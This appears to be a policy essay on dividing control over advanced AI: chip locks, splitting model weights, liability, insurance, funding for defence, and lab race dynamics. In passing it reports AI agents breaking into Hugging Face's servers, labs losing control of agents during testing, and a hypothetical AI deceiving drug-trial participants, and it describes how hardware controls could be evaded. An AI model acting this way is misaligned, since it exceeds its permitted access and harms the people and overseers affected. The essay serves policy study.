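Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, would let the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, each halt AI chips. Scott Alexander describes how this would work in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Eventually, cryptographic software would let either country stop the chips at any time. AI would keep running only while both countries allowed it, which makes this a two-of-two rule, with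 a 1% chance of capture and a 19% chance of being blocked using the numbers above.

The two governments distrust each other, which helps because rivals are less likely to be captured together. But they also share an interest in dominating everyone else. Buterin's requirement for a body without military ties addresses that problem, although he does not explain how to protect such a body from pressure by states with armies.

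*Introducing Plan A* says that the agreement has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can audit. *5 plan a scenarios* says the plan would put computers in particular countries outside the agreement, under military watch, but raises the question of whether this is plausible.

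Plan A tries to spread power as well as slow AI down. Companies would have to publish their research, though not their model weights, and work under a common limit on computing power. The plan predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as a ban on training new open-weight models, and leave out the parts that spread it. The worry is well founded, since a government has an incentive to leave out measures that reduce its own control.

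### Splitting a model's weights

Buterin's November 2026 essay also led to discussion of a form of shared control narrower than a pause, which stops AI for everyone. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights across jurisdictions, so that no organisation could easily control the complete set. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes this kind of protection as part of a wider programme of public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

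Secret sharing is one of several ways engineers could split a model among keyholders. It would protect the stored weights well, but the keyholders would have to reassemble them to run the model, and anyone who controlled the computer they used could take a copy.

Each country could instead hold some of the model's layers, which are the successive stages of its calculation. Each site would run its layers and pass the result to the next. If three sites are 6,000 kilometres apart, a signal through optical fibre takes about 30 milliseconds between each pair. Every new token has to go round all three, which takes at least 90 milliseconds, so one conversation could produce at most about 11 tokens per second. That is fast enough for a person reading along, and the sites could serve many conversations at once, but it would be slow for an AI agent that has to write millions of tokens in sequence.

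This method gives each site some of the model's actual layers, so someone with two-thirds of them might be able to train a replacement for the rest at much less than the original cost. Secure multi-party computation avoids this weakness by letting sites calculate with secret shares of the model without reassembling them, but it is extremely slow. In *PUMA* (2023), Ye Dong and colleagues needed about five minutes to generate one token from a model with seven billion parameters, which is far smaller than today's best models.

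Splitting also has to begin during training, with the model trained across several sites, because whoever trains a model normally has all its weights at the end. Otherwise, other countries would have to trust that the lab had deleted its copy. Customers could still use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities. Splitting one model also doesn't stop another lab from building an equally powerful one, so it divides control only over models whose makers agree to it.

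### Whether the hardware could work

Parts of Buterin's hardware scheme already exist. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers found that many AI chips have much of the necessary technology, including components that check whether software carries an approved signature. Chipmakers did not design this technology to withstand an owner with a government's resources. Alexander acknowledges that Plan A's cryptographic switch might not be ready in time, in which case the plan would have to rely on cruder kill switches.

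Putting locks only on new chips would leave existing chips unlocked. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling about every ten months. If every new chip had a lock from tomorrow and that growth continued, locked chips would make up 90% of the total after 2.8 years and 99% after 5.5. Petrie's design might shorten the wait, because an update to built-in software could add the lock to some existing chips. Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the features the design needed. But an owner who expects a pause has a strong reason to refuse the update.

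Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, 2024) describes how to check this without a satellite tracker. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Canada, but not which building it is in. Nvidia developed location software in 2025 but made installation optional for customers.

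The industry is much more opposed to kill switches. Nvidia argued in 2025 that they would be a gift to hackers and hostile states, shortly after Chinese officials questioned the company about suspected backdoors in its chips. The objection is serious because an attacker who stopped the weekly signatures would stop most of the world's AI. It is also a reason to prefer several keyholders to a switch controlled by one manufacturer or government.

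Owners could try to remove the lock. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD's secure hardware and defeat a check on Nvidia chips that relied on that hardware. The attack needs physical access, which the owner of a data centre always has. Tampering with 100,000 chips without an inspector noticing would be far harder than tampering with one, so the lock protects better against large projects than against small ones.

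Ordinary computers are a less promising way to evade the rules, since distributed training is still far behind the frontier. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could assemble in secret. If production of these devices roughly doubled, Plan A would limit it or have the chips redesigned so that they could not train AI.

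Control over AI is hardest to divide when armed forces are involved. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, yet safety laws normally exempt them. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. He hopes that a lock in every chip would make exemptions technically difficult, but a state with its own factory could order chips without the lock. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so random inspections might catch this if the state let inspectors in. No major power has agreed to let foreign bodies decide each week whether its military AI keeps running.

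The lock also depends on its cryptography. If the keyholders all used the same algorithm, someone who could forge one signature could probably forge all three. After the disclosures of December 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) advised readers in *AI #197* to upgrade their cryptography. The keyholders should do the same, and each should use a different algorithm. The system for updating the chips would also need threshold control, because otherwise whoever ran it could switch the lock off.

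Regulators have started imposing smaller controls on chips. According to Alexander, in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify certain customers, certify their physical security and have a laboratory test the chips' performance. He estimates that Plan A's rules would make chips one of the most heavily regulated American industries, but compares them to the controls on factories that make addictive medicines, which have not created a surveillance state. The comparison works well for registration and inspections, but not for the power to switch off the whole world's supply within a week, which no regulator of medicines has.

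### Law, company policy and proposals

Hardware can stop AI, but most checks on a lab or a government work while AI is running. Few of them are law.

| Check | In law | Company policy or voluntary promise | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses illegal orders | No general duty | Anthropic's rules for Claude | A legal duty, especially for AI in government |
| Outside evaluators | EU law requires testing of the most capable models | Most outside testing, and the EU's code for it | Permanent, compulsory access inside labs |
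| Whistleblower protection | California and the EU | Companies' internal reporting channels | A US federal law for AI workers |
| Equal access for legislatures and courts | No guarantee | Ordinary commercial products | Access to the models that the executive uses |
| Multinational development | None for frontier AI | None | Several designs |
| Manchester Compact | No | No | Yes |

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, even when their user or owner orders them. This would restore some of the protection lost when automation replaces people who could refuse such orders. O'Keefe and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI in government, where officials could use obedient agents to break the law. The law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them any rights.

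The proposal works only as well as the law does. A leader who controls the legislature can make a purge legal, and one who controls the courts can have an ambiguous law interpreted as he likes. The proposal would still help against a coup that starts with a clearly illegal order, such as an order to arrest the judges.

Developers also cannot guarantee that a model will obey the law. The UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November 2026 that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Anyone who controls the weights can also retrain the model. But retraining takes time and may involve people who could raise the alarm, so even imperfect refusal to follow illegal orders would make a coup harder.

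Anthropic has adopted part of the idea in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which forbids the model from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme power. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general models and allows for specialised ones that do not fully fit it. Those exceptions deserve the closest attention, because plotters in a government would be more likely to use a specialised model than the public one.

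Outside evaluators could check what a lab has built and who can use it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, but the code of practice that covers independent evaluators is voluntary. In the United States, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that company executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September. The commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. A board that the chief executive dominates is not an independent check, so the commitment adds little protection against a coup from inside a lab.

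*total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, is hopeful about embedding assessors in labs, which Amodei also wants in legislation. But it warns that anything short of full transparency about research would make it harder to know whether powerful AI can be trusted. However, rivals could copy research that labs fully disclose. A sensible compromise would be to give assessors from several organisations the right to inspect everything, with a duty to report only dangers.

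Employees may see dangers in their work that evaluators miss. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected certain staff at frontier labs who report a catastrophic danger, and has required large labs to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law mainly protects people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may have less protection. In August 2026, the EU extended its whistleblower rules to cover breaches of the AI Act. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers throughout the United States.

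These laws become less effective as labs automate their research. According to the AI Security Institute's letter, OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. If agents do most of the research, fewer people will see anything worth reporting. Labs could train the agents to report serious crimes to an outside body, but false alarms would be common unless a person checked the reports first.

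Legislatures and courts need good AI of their own to supervise an executive that uses it. Fisher argues that new laws will not be enough, because a government running on superintelligence could outpace anyone trying to enforce them. He wants legislators and judges to use AI to extend their oversight, with people still in charge, and wants the system designed on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant. The US House of Representatives began offering Microsoft's Copilot to its staff in 2025, but Copilot is an office product that its supplier can withdraw. A real check would give legislatures and courts a legal right to models as strong as the executive's, on computers that the executive cannot switch off.

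Several countries could also develop the strongest AI together. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar draw on the example of Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network. The United States held about 61% of the votes when Intelsat began in 1964, but important decisions also needed support from partners holding another 12.5%. A similar rule could make an American-led AI project acceptable to the United States while preventing it from making important decisions alone.

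Such a project would put the best researchers, chips and models in one organisation, with few rivals strong enough to resist it. A faction that captured the project's leadership would gain more power than it could by capturing any single lab today. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to establish protections against a coup before they centralise development. Intelsat is also a lower-stakes precedent, since nobody could use its satellites to overthrow a member state.

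### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to agree some common rules without a joint project. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
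- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Independent checks and open reporting would make exclusive access and hidden loyalties harder to conceal. The Compact says less about leaders who misuse AI that they legally control. Burnham wants "elected governments" to shape AI's future, but *AI-Enabled Coups* includes elected governments among those who might plot a coup. The announcement also sets no penalty for breaking the rules and gives inspectors no right of entry.

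The AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies. This could be useful to countries that cannot afford their own institute, even if the Compact fails.

Agreement will be difficult, because the G20 decides by consensus. If each of its 21 members had an independent 5% chance of refusing, there would be only a 34% chance that all of them would agree. To get unanimous support, Britain may have to weaken the text until it requires little of the countries with the strongest AI. A smaller agreement that included the United States and China would cover most frontier development, but would leave other countries without a vote.

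Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could require independent evaluations and protect whistleblowers there while the G20 negotiates.

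## Paying for defence: liability and public funding

Somebody has to pay for air filters, respirators and the repair of open-source software, even if an agreement like the Manchester Compact obliges labs to report risks. Suppose a filter costs a school $1,000, saves it $600 in sick leave, and saves $2,000 for families who never enter the building. The school and the families together would gain $1,600, but the school would lose $400, so it doesn't buy the filter.

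Knowledge is even harder to sell. *The limits of liability* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, describes AI safety research as a public good, because many labs can use the same finding and it is difficult to exclude those that did not pay. Open designs have the same problem, because once a company publishes its vaccine recipe, competitors can sell the vaccine without having paid for the research. Buterin accepts that d/acc makes this worse, since removing central points of control also removes many of the points where a business could charge. He notes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, are proprietary, and thinks this reduces public trust in them.

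Liability can make people pay for the risks they create, but Weil points out that it does not solve the public-good problem. Shared defences also need subsidies, prizes or charity.

### Four groups who could be liable

Buterin likes liability because it does not depend on details of today's technology. By contrast, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a very strong model for a reported $6 million.

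Buterin would start by making users liable, because they decide what an AI does. Users who might have to pay for an AI's actions would prefer tools that keep checking with them about what they want. Labs would also have less reason to spy on customers or shut out whole countries. Many users are anonymous or have too little money to pay for a catastrophe. Buterin replies that the average customer can be held liable and would demand products that carry little legal risk. This argument works for customers such as banks, but it doesn't address the risk from terrorists.

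Buterin therefore also considers liability for deployers, who offer models as a service, and developers, who build them. Both have money and influence over safety. Critics worry that such liability would be unworkable for open models. In response, Buterin proposes a kind of "tax" on control, under which companies that keep control of a product must use part of that control for public purposes. He expects the most powerful models to be closed anyway. But open models are only three to six months behind, so a rule that exempts them would soon exempt capabilities that were recently at the frontier.

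His most unusual proposal is to hold the owner of any equipment liable if an AI takes it over while causing a catastrophe. This would give every cloud company, hospital and biology laboratory a reason to improve its security, but it would also make some victims pay. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had used its servers to cripple a power grid, Hugging Face could have owed compensation for an attack it did not start. It would be fairer to hold owners liable only if they had neglected basic precautions, such as installing a patch that had been available for months.

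### When the harm is larger than the company

If a lab's model has a 0.1% chance per year of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But a lab with $10 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. The lab has a financial reason to spend up to that amount on removing the risk, although removing it is worth 100 times as much to society. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof.

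Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers which AI companies could pay a $20 billion bill. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if investors gave them more money. Both have grown a lot since then, but $1 trillion would still be far more than they could pay. It would use up nearly all of the $1.1 trillion in spare capital that American property and casualty insurers hold.

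Compulsory insurance is one remedy. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that the required cover increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A lab that could not get this cover from an insurer, or the money from investors instead, could not deploy the model. However, Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. Ordinary policies already exclude war, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that insurers are preparing to exclude AI risks too. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

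In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that frontier labs insure one another through a jointly owned mutual, as operators of nuclear power stations do. Each member would then have a reason to check the others' safety. Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. A single mutual would concentrate power, because the established labs could keep a new competitor off the market by refusing to insure it.

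Weil's own remedy is to punish near misses. In his example, an AI running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the AI carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, so it awards each victim another $20 million. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests diverting part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

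These awards would be 200 times the victims' losses, but the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the loss. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness, so legislators would probably have to change the law. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) adds that juries would estimate the odds of catastrophe inconsistently, and that labs might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good engineers. Labs could also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents but not large ones, a danger Weil acknowledges in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He wants awards to depend heavily on whether preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

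The third remedy is state backing. Under America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of harm from a nuclear accident, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government takes on the rest. Weil rejects this model for AI because nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI safe, whereas regulators know how to do this for reactors. He wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the objection that the public would pay for the losses while companies kept the profits.

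To meet that objection, Trout (2024) proposes charging labs a fee based on the risk of each training run. The government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the labs, and would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory, honesty is then the best strategy for each respondent if most of the others are honest. The government could leave out a lab's own answer when calculating that lab's fee.

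The table applies these remedies to the lab with $10 billion in assets. It assumes that insurance costs exactly what the insurer expects to pay out, and that one dangerous deployment in ten leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit.

| Rule | Lab's expected cost per year | Share of the $1 billion expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $10 million | 1% |
| Ordinary liability and $20 billion of compulsory insurance | $30 million | 3% |
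| Punitive damages for near misses alone | $100 million | 10% |
| Government fee based on an accurate risk estimate | $1 billion | 100% |

The government fee comes closest to the full cost, but only if the risk estimate is right. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk easily differ by a factor of ten, and if the experts put the risk at 0.01%, the fee falls to $100 million. The agency running the scheme would also have considerable power over which labs could afford to train a model.

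### The law in 2026

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so most cases depend on state law. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only for breaking its rules on safety plans and reporting.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone,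 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California relies on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, any profits from the alleged violations, and a court order to change how the company works. The penalties would total only $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, but far more if it counted every misled customer. The court order could matter more than the penalties because it could force OpenAI to change its testing before a worse accident.

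Florida's suit, filed in June, concerns harm to ChatGPT users. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

The European Union has gone further for ordinary products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was careless, and courts can presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. Free software developed outside commercial activity is exempt. The European Commission dropped a separate AI liability directive in 2025, after governments and companies failed to agree. None of these rules deals with harm that exceeds what the company can pay.

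Liability also has little effect on governments. Many are immune from lawsuits, and Weil notes that officials respond more to political pressure than to financial penalties. And developers could move to countries with weaker rules unless governments agreed to enforce one another's judgments.

### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a way to let many small donors direct a large public fund. Under quadratic funding, a project that receives gifts c₁, c₂ and so on gets:

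total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A hundred gifts of $1 yield $10,000 (100²), of which donors give $100 and the fund adds $9,900. One gift of $100 yields $100, so the fund adds nothing.

The formula makes each donor act almost as if they were deciding for the whole group. When 100 people have each given $1, a donor who adds one more cent increases the project's total funding by about $1. This is worthwhile if an extra dollar for the project is worth at least a cent to that donor. If all 100 donors value it that much, the extra dollar is worth at least $1 to them together, so the project should get it.

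Real funds have limited budgets, so they usually scale the additions down. Suppose project A gets 100 gifts of $1 and project B gets ten gifts of $10. The formula would add $9,900 to A and $900 to B. If the fund has only $5,400, half that total, it adds $4,950 to A and $450 to B, although each project raised $100 from its donors.

Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, has used the method since 2019 and distributed more than $60 million. Most of the money went to projects linked to Ethereum, but in 2020 Gitcoin added a category for public health during the pandemic. Small projects have received money they would have struggled to get from investors. There is little evidence on whether donors chose better than a panel of experts would have.

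Cheating is a serious problem. If project A's 100 donors were one person with 100 accounts, that person would have turned $100 into $5,050. Groups can also agree to support one another's projects, and some of Gitcoin's donors gave tiny amounts in the hope that projects would later reward them with free cryptocurrency. Gitcoin responded with identity checks and formulas that add less money when the same people keep supporting the same projects. These measures make fraud harder, but they can penalise real communities and people who want to stay anonymous.

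Buterin also acknowledges that the method easily becomes a popularity contest. Donors notice an app they use every day but not the obscure code it depends on, which may be what an attacker would target.

### Retroactive and deep funding

Retroactive funding rewards projects after they have proved useful, because it is easier to judge what helped than to predict what will. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, gave 501 projects about $100 million worth of its tokens this way in early 2024. Expert judges are less swayed by popularity than the public, but Buterin warns that personal ties to the judges then matter more. The rewards also come too late to cover a project's starting costs. A defence can be valuable even if the attack never comes, so judges would have to reward things they can measure, such as how many buildings have clean air.

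Deep funding, Buterin's latest idea, asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. It doesn't ask what a project is worth to humanity, because people's answers to such broad questions can be insensitive to scale. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Each juror answers a small random sample of the questions. Anyone can enter an AI model that answers all of them, and the system combines the models in the proportions that best match the jurors' answers.

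Suppose jurors give project A 60% of the credit in a comparison with project B. If one model's estimate is 80% and another's is 40%, an equal mixture of the two matches the jurors' answer. The system would then use that mixture for comparisons that no juror has seen. In practice, it would choose the mixture that best fits many of the jurors' answers at once.

Deep funding could direct money to neglected software at the bottom of a long chain of dependencies. It also lets jurors think carefully about a few questions. But the models can learn the jurors' prejudices, and project teams may learn to present their work in ways the models rate highly. It needs much more testing before anyone uses it to distribute a national biosecurity budget.

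### Ordinary ways to pay

Governments and charities already have simpler tools.

| Method | Who chooses | When the money comes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Officials or foundation staff | Before the work | The funder pays even if it fails |
| Procurement | The buyer | Usually on delivery | Large, established suppliers have an advantage |
| Prize | Judges with a published test | After success | Losers have to cover their own costs |
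| Advance purchase commitment | A buyer who sets the requirements | Once a product meets them | The requirements may turn out to be wrong |
| Quadratic funding | Many small donors | Usually early | Popularity contests and fake accounts |
| Retroactive funding | Expert judges | After success | Personal ties, and no money to start |
| Deep funding | Jurors and AI models | Usually after success | Models may copy jurors' mistakes |

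Prizes have worked well in computer security. The US military research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws, with $29.5 million in prizes. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. The finalists agreed to publish their systems as open source so that the public could use them.

An advance purchase commitment suits a product with no reliable customers. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries at an agreed price. The vaccines reached about 150 million children. But manufacturers were already close to having suitable vaccines, so the programme is better evidence that commitments can expand production than that they can lead to new inventions.

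Procurement and purchase commitments are probably better for respirators and vaccines than newer methods such as quadratic and deep funding, because governments know roughly what they need and have to buy in bulk. The newer methods make more sense for small open-source projects that officials would never hear about.

### Who pays for defence now

No single account covers spending on defensive technology, but some of the clearer examples from 2025 and 2026 give a sense of its size.

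| Source | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA, annual budget | Medical defences against pandemics and attacks | About $1 billion |
| US wastewater system, annual budget before the proposed cut | Early detection of disease | About $125 million |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Free use of a model to find software flaws | Up to $100 million |
| Vitalik Buterin, January 2026 | Open and secure software and hardware, over several years | About $45 million |
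| Anthropic, August 2026 | Support for open-source maintainers | $35 million |
| DARPA's contest, ending in 2025 | AI that repairs software | $29.5 million |
| Investors in Red Queen Bio | Treatments against bioterrorism | $15 million |

These amounts total about $1.4 billion, though they cover different periods. Trout and colleagues cite a projection that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, or $1.4 billion roughly every 30 hours.

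The comparison leaves out a lot of defensive spending. The research company Gartner expected organisations to spend $213 billion on information security in 2025. But most of that protects the organisations that pay for it, while a volunteer who maintains software used by thousands of companies may receive nothing. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", which would change the comparison if much of it went to shared defences, but its original announcement gave no timetable.

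### Giving defenders a share of AI labour

Labs could also contribute their AI's work to defence. A lab might reserve 5% of its computing power for agents that repair open-source software, design vaccines or study how to keep AI under control. Unlike a fixed grant, this contribution would grow as the lab's models and computers improved. If AI companies worldwide spent $400 billion a year on infrastructure, a 5% share would be worth about $20 billion a year.

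Each lab has a reason to devote little computing power to defence, because that power can't then earn money or train the next model. A joint commitment would reduce the disadvantage to any one lab, provided outsiders could check that labs kept it. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that year that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

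A useful commitment would therefore have to define defence narrowly enough to exclude work that mainly improves the lab's own products, and let an independent auditor see how the lab uses its computers. Hospitals, software maintainers and public health agencies could choose the tasks, so that the lab did not decide alone which threats to defend against. These organisations would also need money for staff, because software maintainers already struggle to keep up with the flaws AI finds, and more AI labour doesn't replace the people needed for physical work such as installing air filters.

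## The case for a single trusted leader, and the replies

The best case for concentrating control starts from the possibility that dangerous AI will arrive before the defences against it. Installing air filters in every school, for example, would take years, however much AI labour the labs donated. If the defences will come too late and several labs are racing to build dangerous AI, the safest realistic outcome may be that one careful lab builds it first and uses its lead to slow down.

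### How short the time may be

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, even the author who expected this soonest gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. They now also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

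Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They infer from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

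Several ways of extending the trend give similar dates. Projecting the recent pace of progress gives July or September 2027, and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated give late 2027. Staff's self-reported productivity gains give mid-2028, while the group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Much of this evidence concerns one company, so the agreement is less impressive than it would be if the forecasts were independent.

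If these dates are roughly right, the new American rules on DNA screening will take full effect around the time AI research can be done without people. The first deadlines for replacing vulnerable government encryption come about three years later.

### Why labs cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice*, a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes teams competing to be the first to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down. The danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about each other's progress.

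A smaller example with made-up numbers shows the problem. Two equally skilled labs can each test their AI thoroughly or skip the tests. Testing leaves a 5% risk of disaster. Skipping the tests leaves a 20% risk but guarantees victory over a rival that tests. If both labs make the same choice, each wins half the time. Each lab values its own success at 1, its rival's success at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. The table gives the average value to one lab.

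| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Lab skips the tests | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Each lab does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip them, the risk rises from 5% to 20%, and both end up worse off than if they had tested. A lab far enough ahead to win even with testing has no such reason to skip the tests, which is the attraction of a single leader.

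But the race also depends on how much each lab minds losing. If the labs valued each other's success at 0.9, a lab whose rival tests would get 0.90 from testing and only 0.80 from skipping, so neither would want to be the first to skip. A lab's belief that nobody else can be trusted with AI therefore helps cause the race.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites the July attack on Hugging Face and warns that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He thinks every lab should act as if the attack had happened to it.

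### Plan C

Scott Alexander's first choice is a pause that all governments agree on. His second, if they don't agree, is Plan C, a pause among the labs that care most about safety. As Buterin summarises it, these labs first widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into aligning one system. They release it at the last moment before less careful labs catch up.

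The pause can last only as long as the lead. The best open-weight models trail the best public models by three to six months, though the labs' lead may be longer if their unreleased models are counted. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. The careful labs might then lose their lead just when they needed it.

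Whether a few months would be enough depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

A lead is also of little use to a lab that misjudges when to stop. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) lists three things that safe development needs: progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold AI development back when necessary. A lead makes restraint easier, but the lab must still work out how dangerous its next model is, and a lab that has spent years trying to win may find reasons to keep going.

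### Should a careful lab stop by itself?

In *Against SURA*, Alexander criticises people who say that a careful lab should simply stop. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By his definition, its supporters want safety-minded labs to stop even if they expect others to race on, employees to resign whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and safety-minded countries to restrict AI regardless of what China does.

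Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reconstructs Alexander's argument before disputing it. In this reconstruction, Alexander argues that a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, so many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on a fallback, Plan C, which needs leading labs full of people who care about alignment. If those people resign, the race continues without them. Alexander therefore wants to campaign for a global pause while keeping Plan C viable.

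Mowshowitz agrees that the fallback matters and calls this Alexander's best point. But he thinks what is right for the world may not be right for each person, since some people can campaign while others prepare. He also expects that moderate forms of stopping would, on balance, help both Plan C and a global pause, though he isn't sure. He thinks anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

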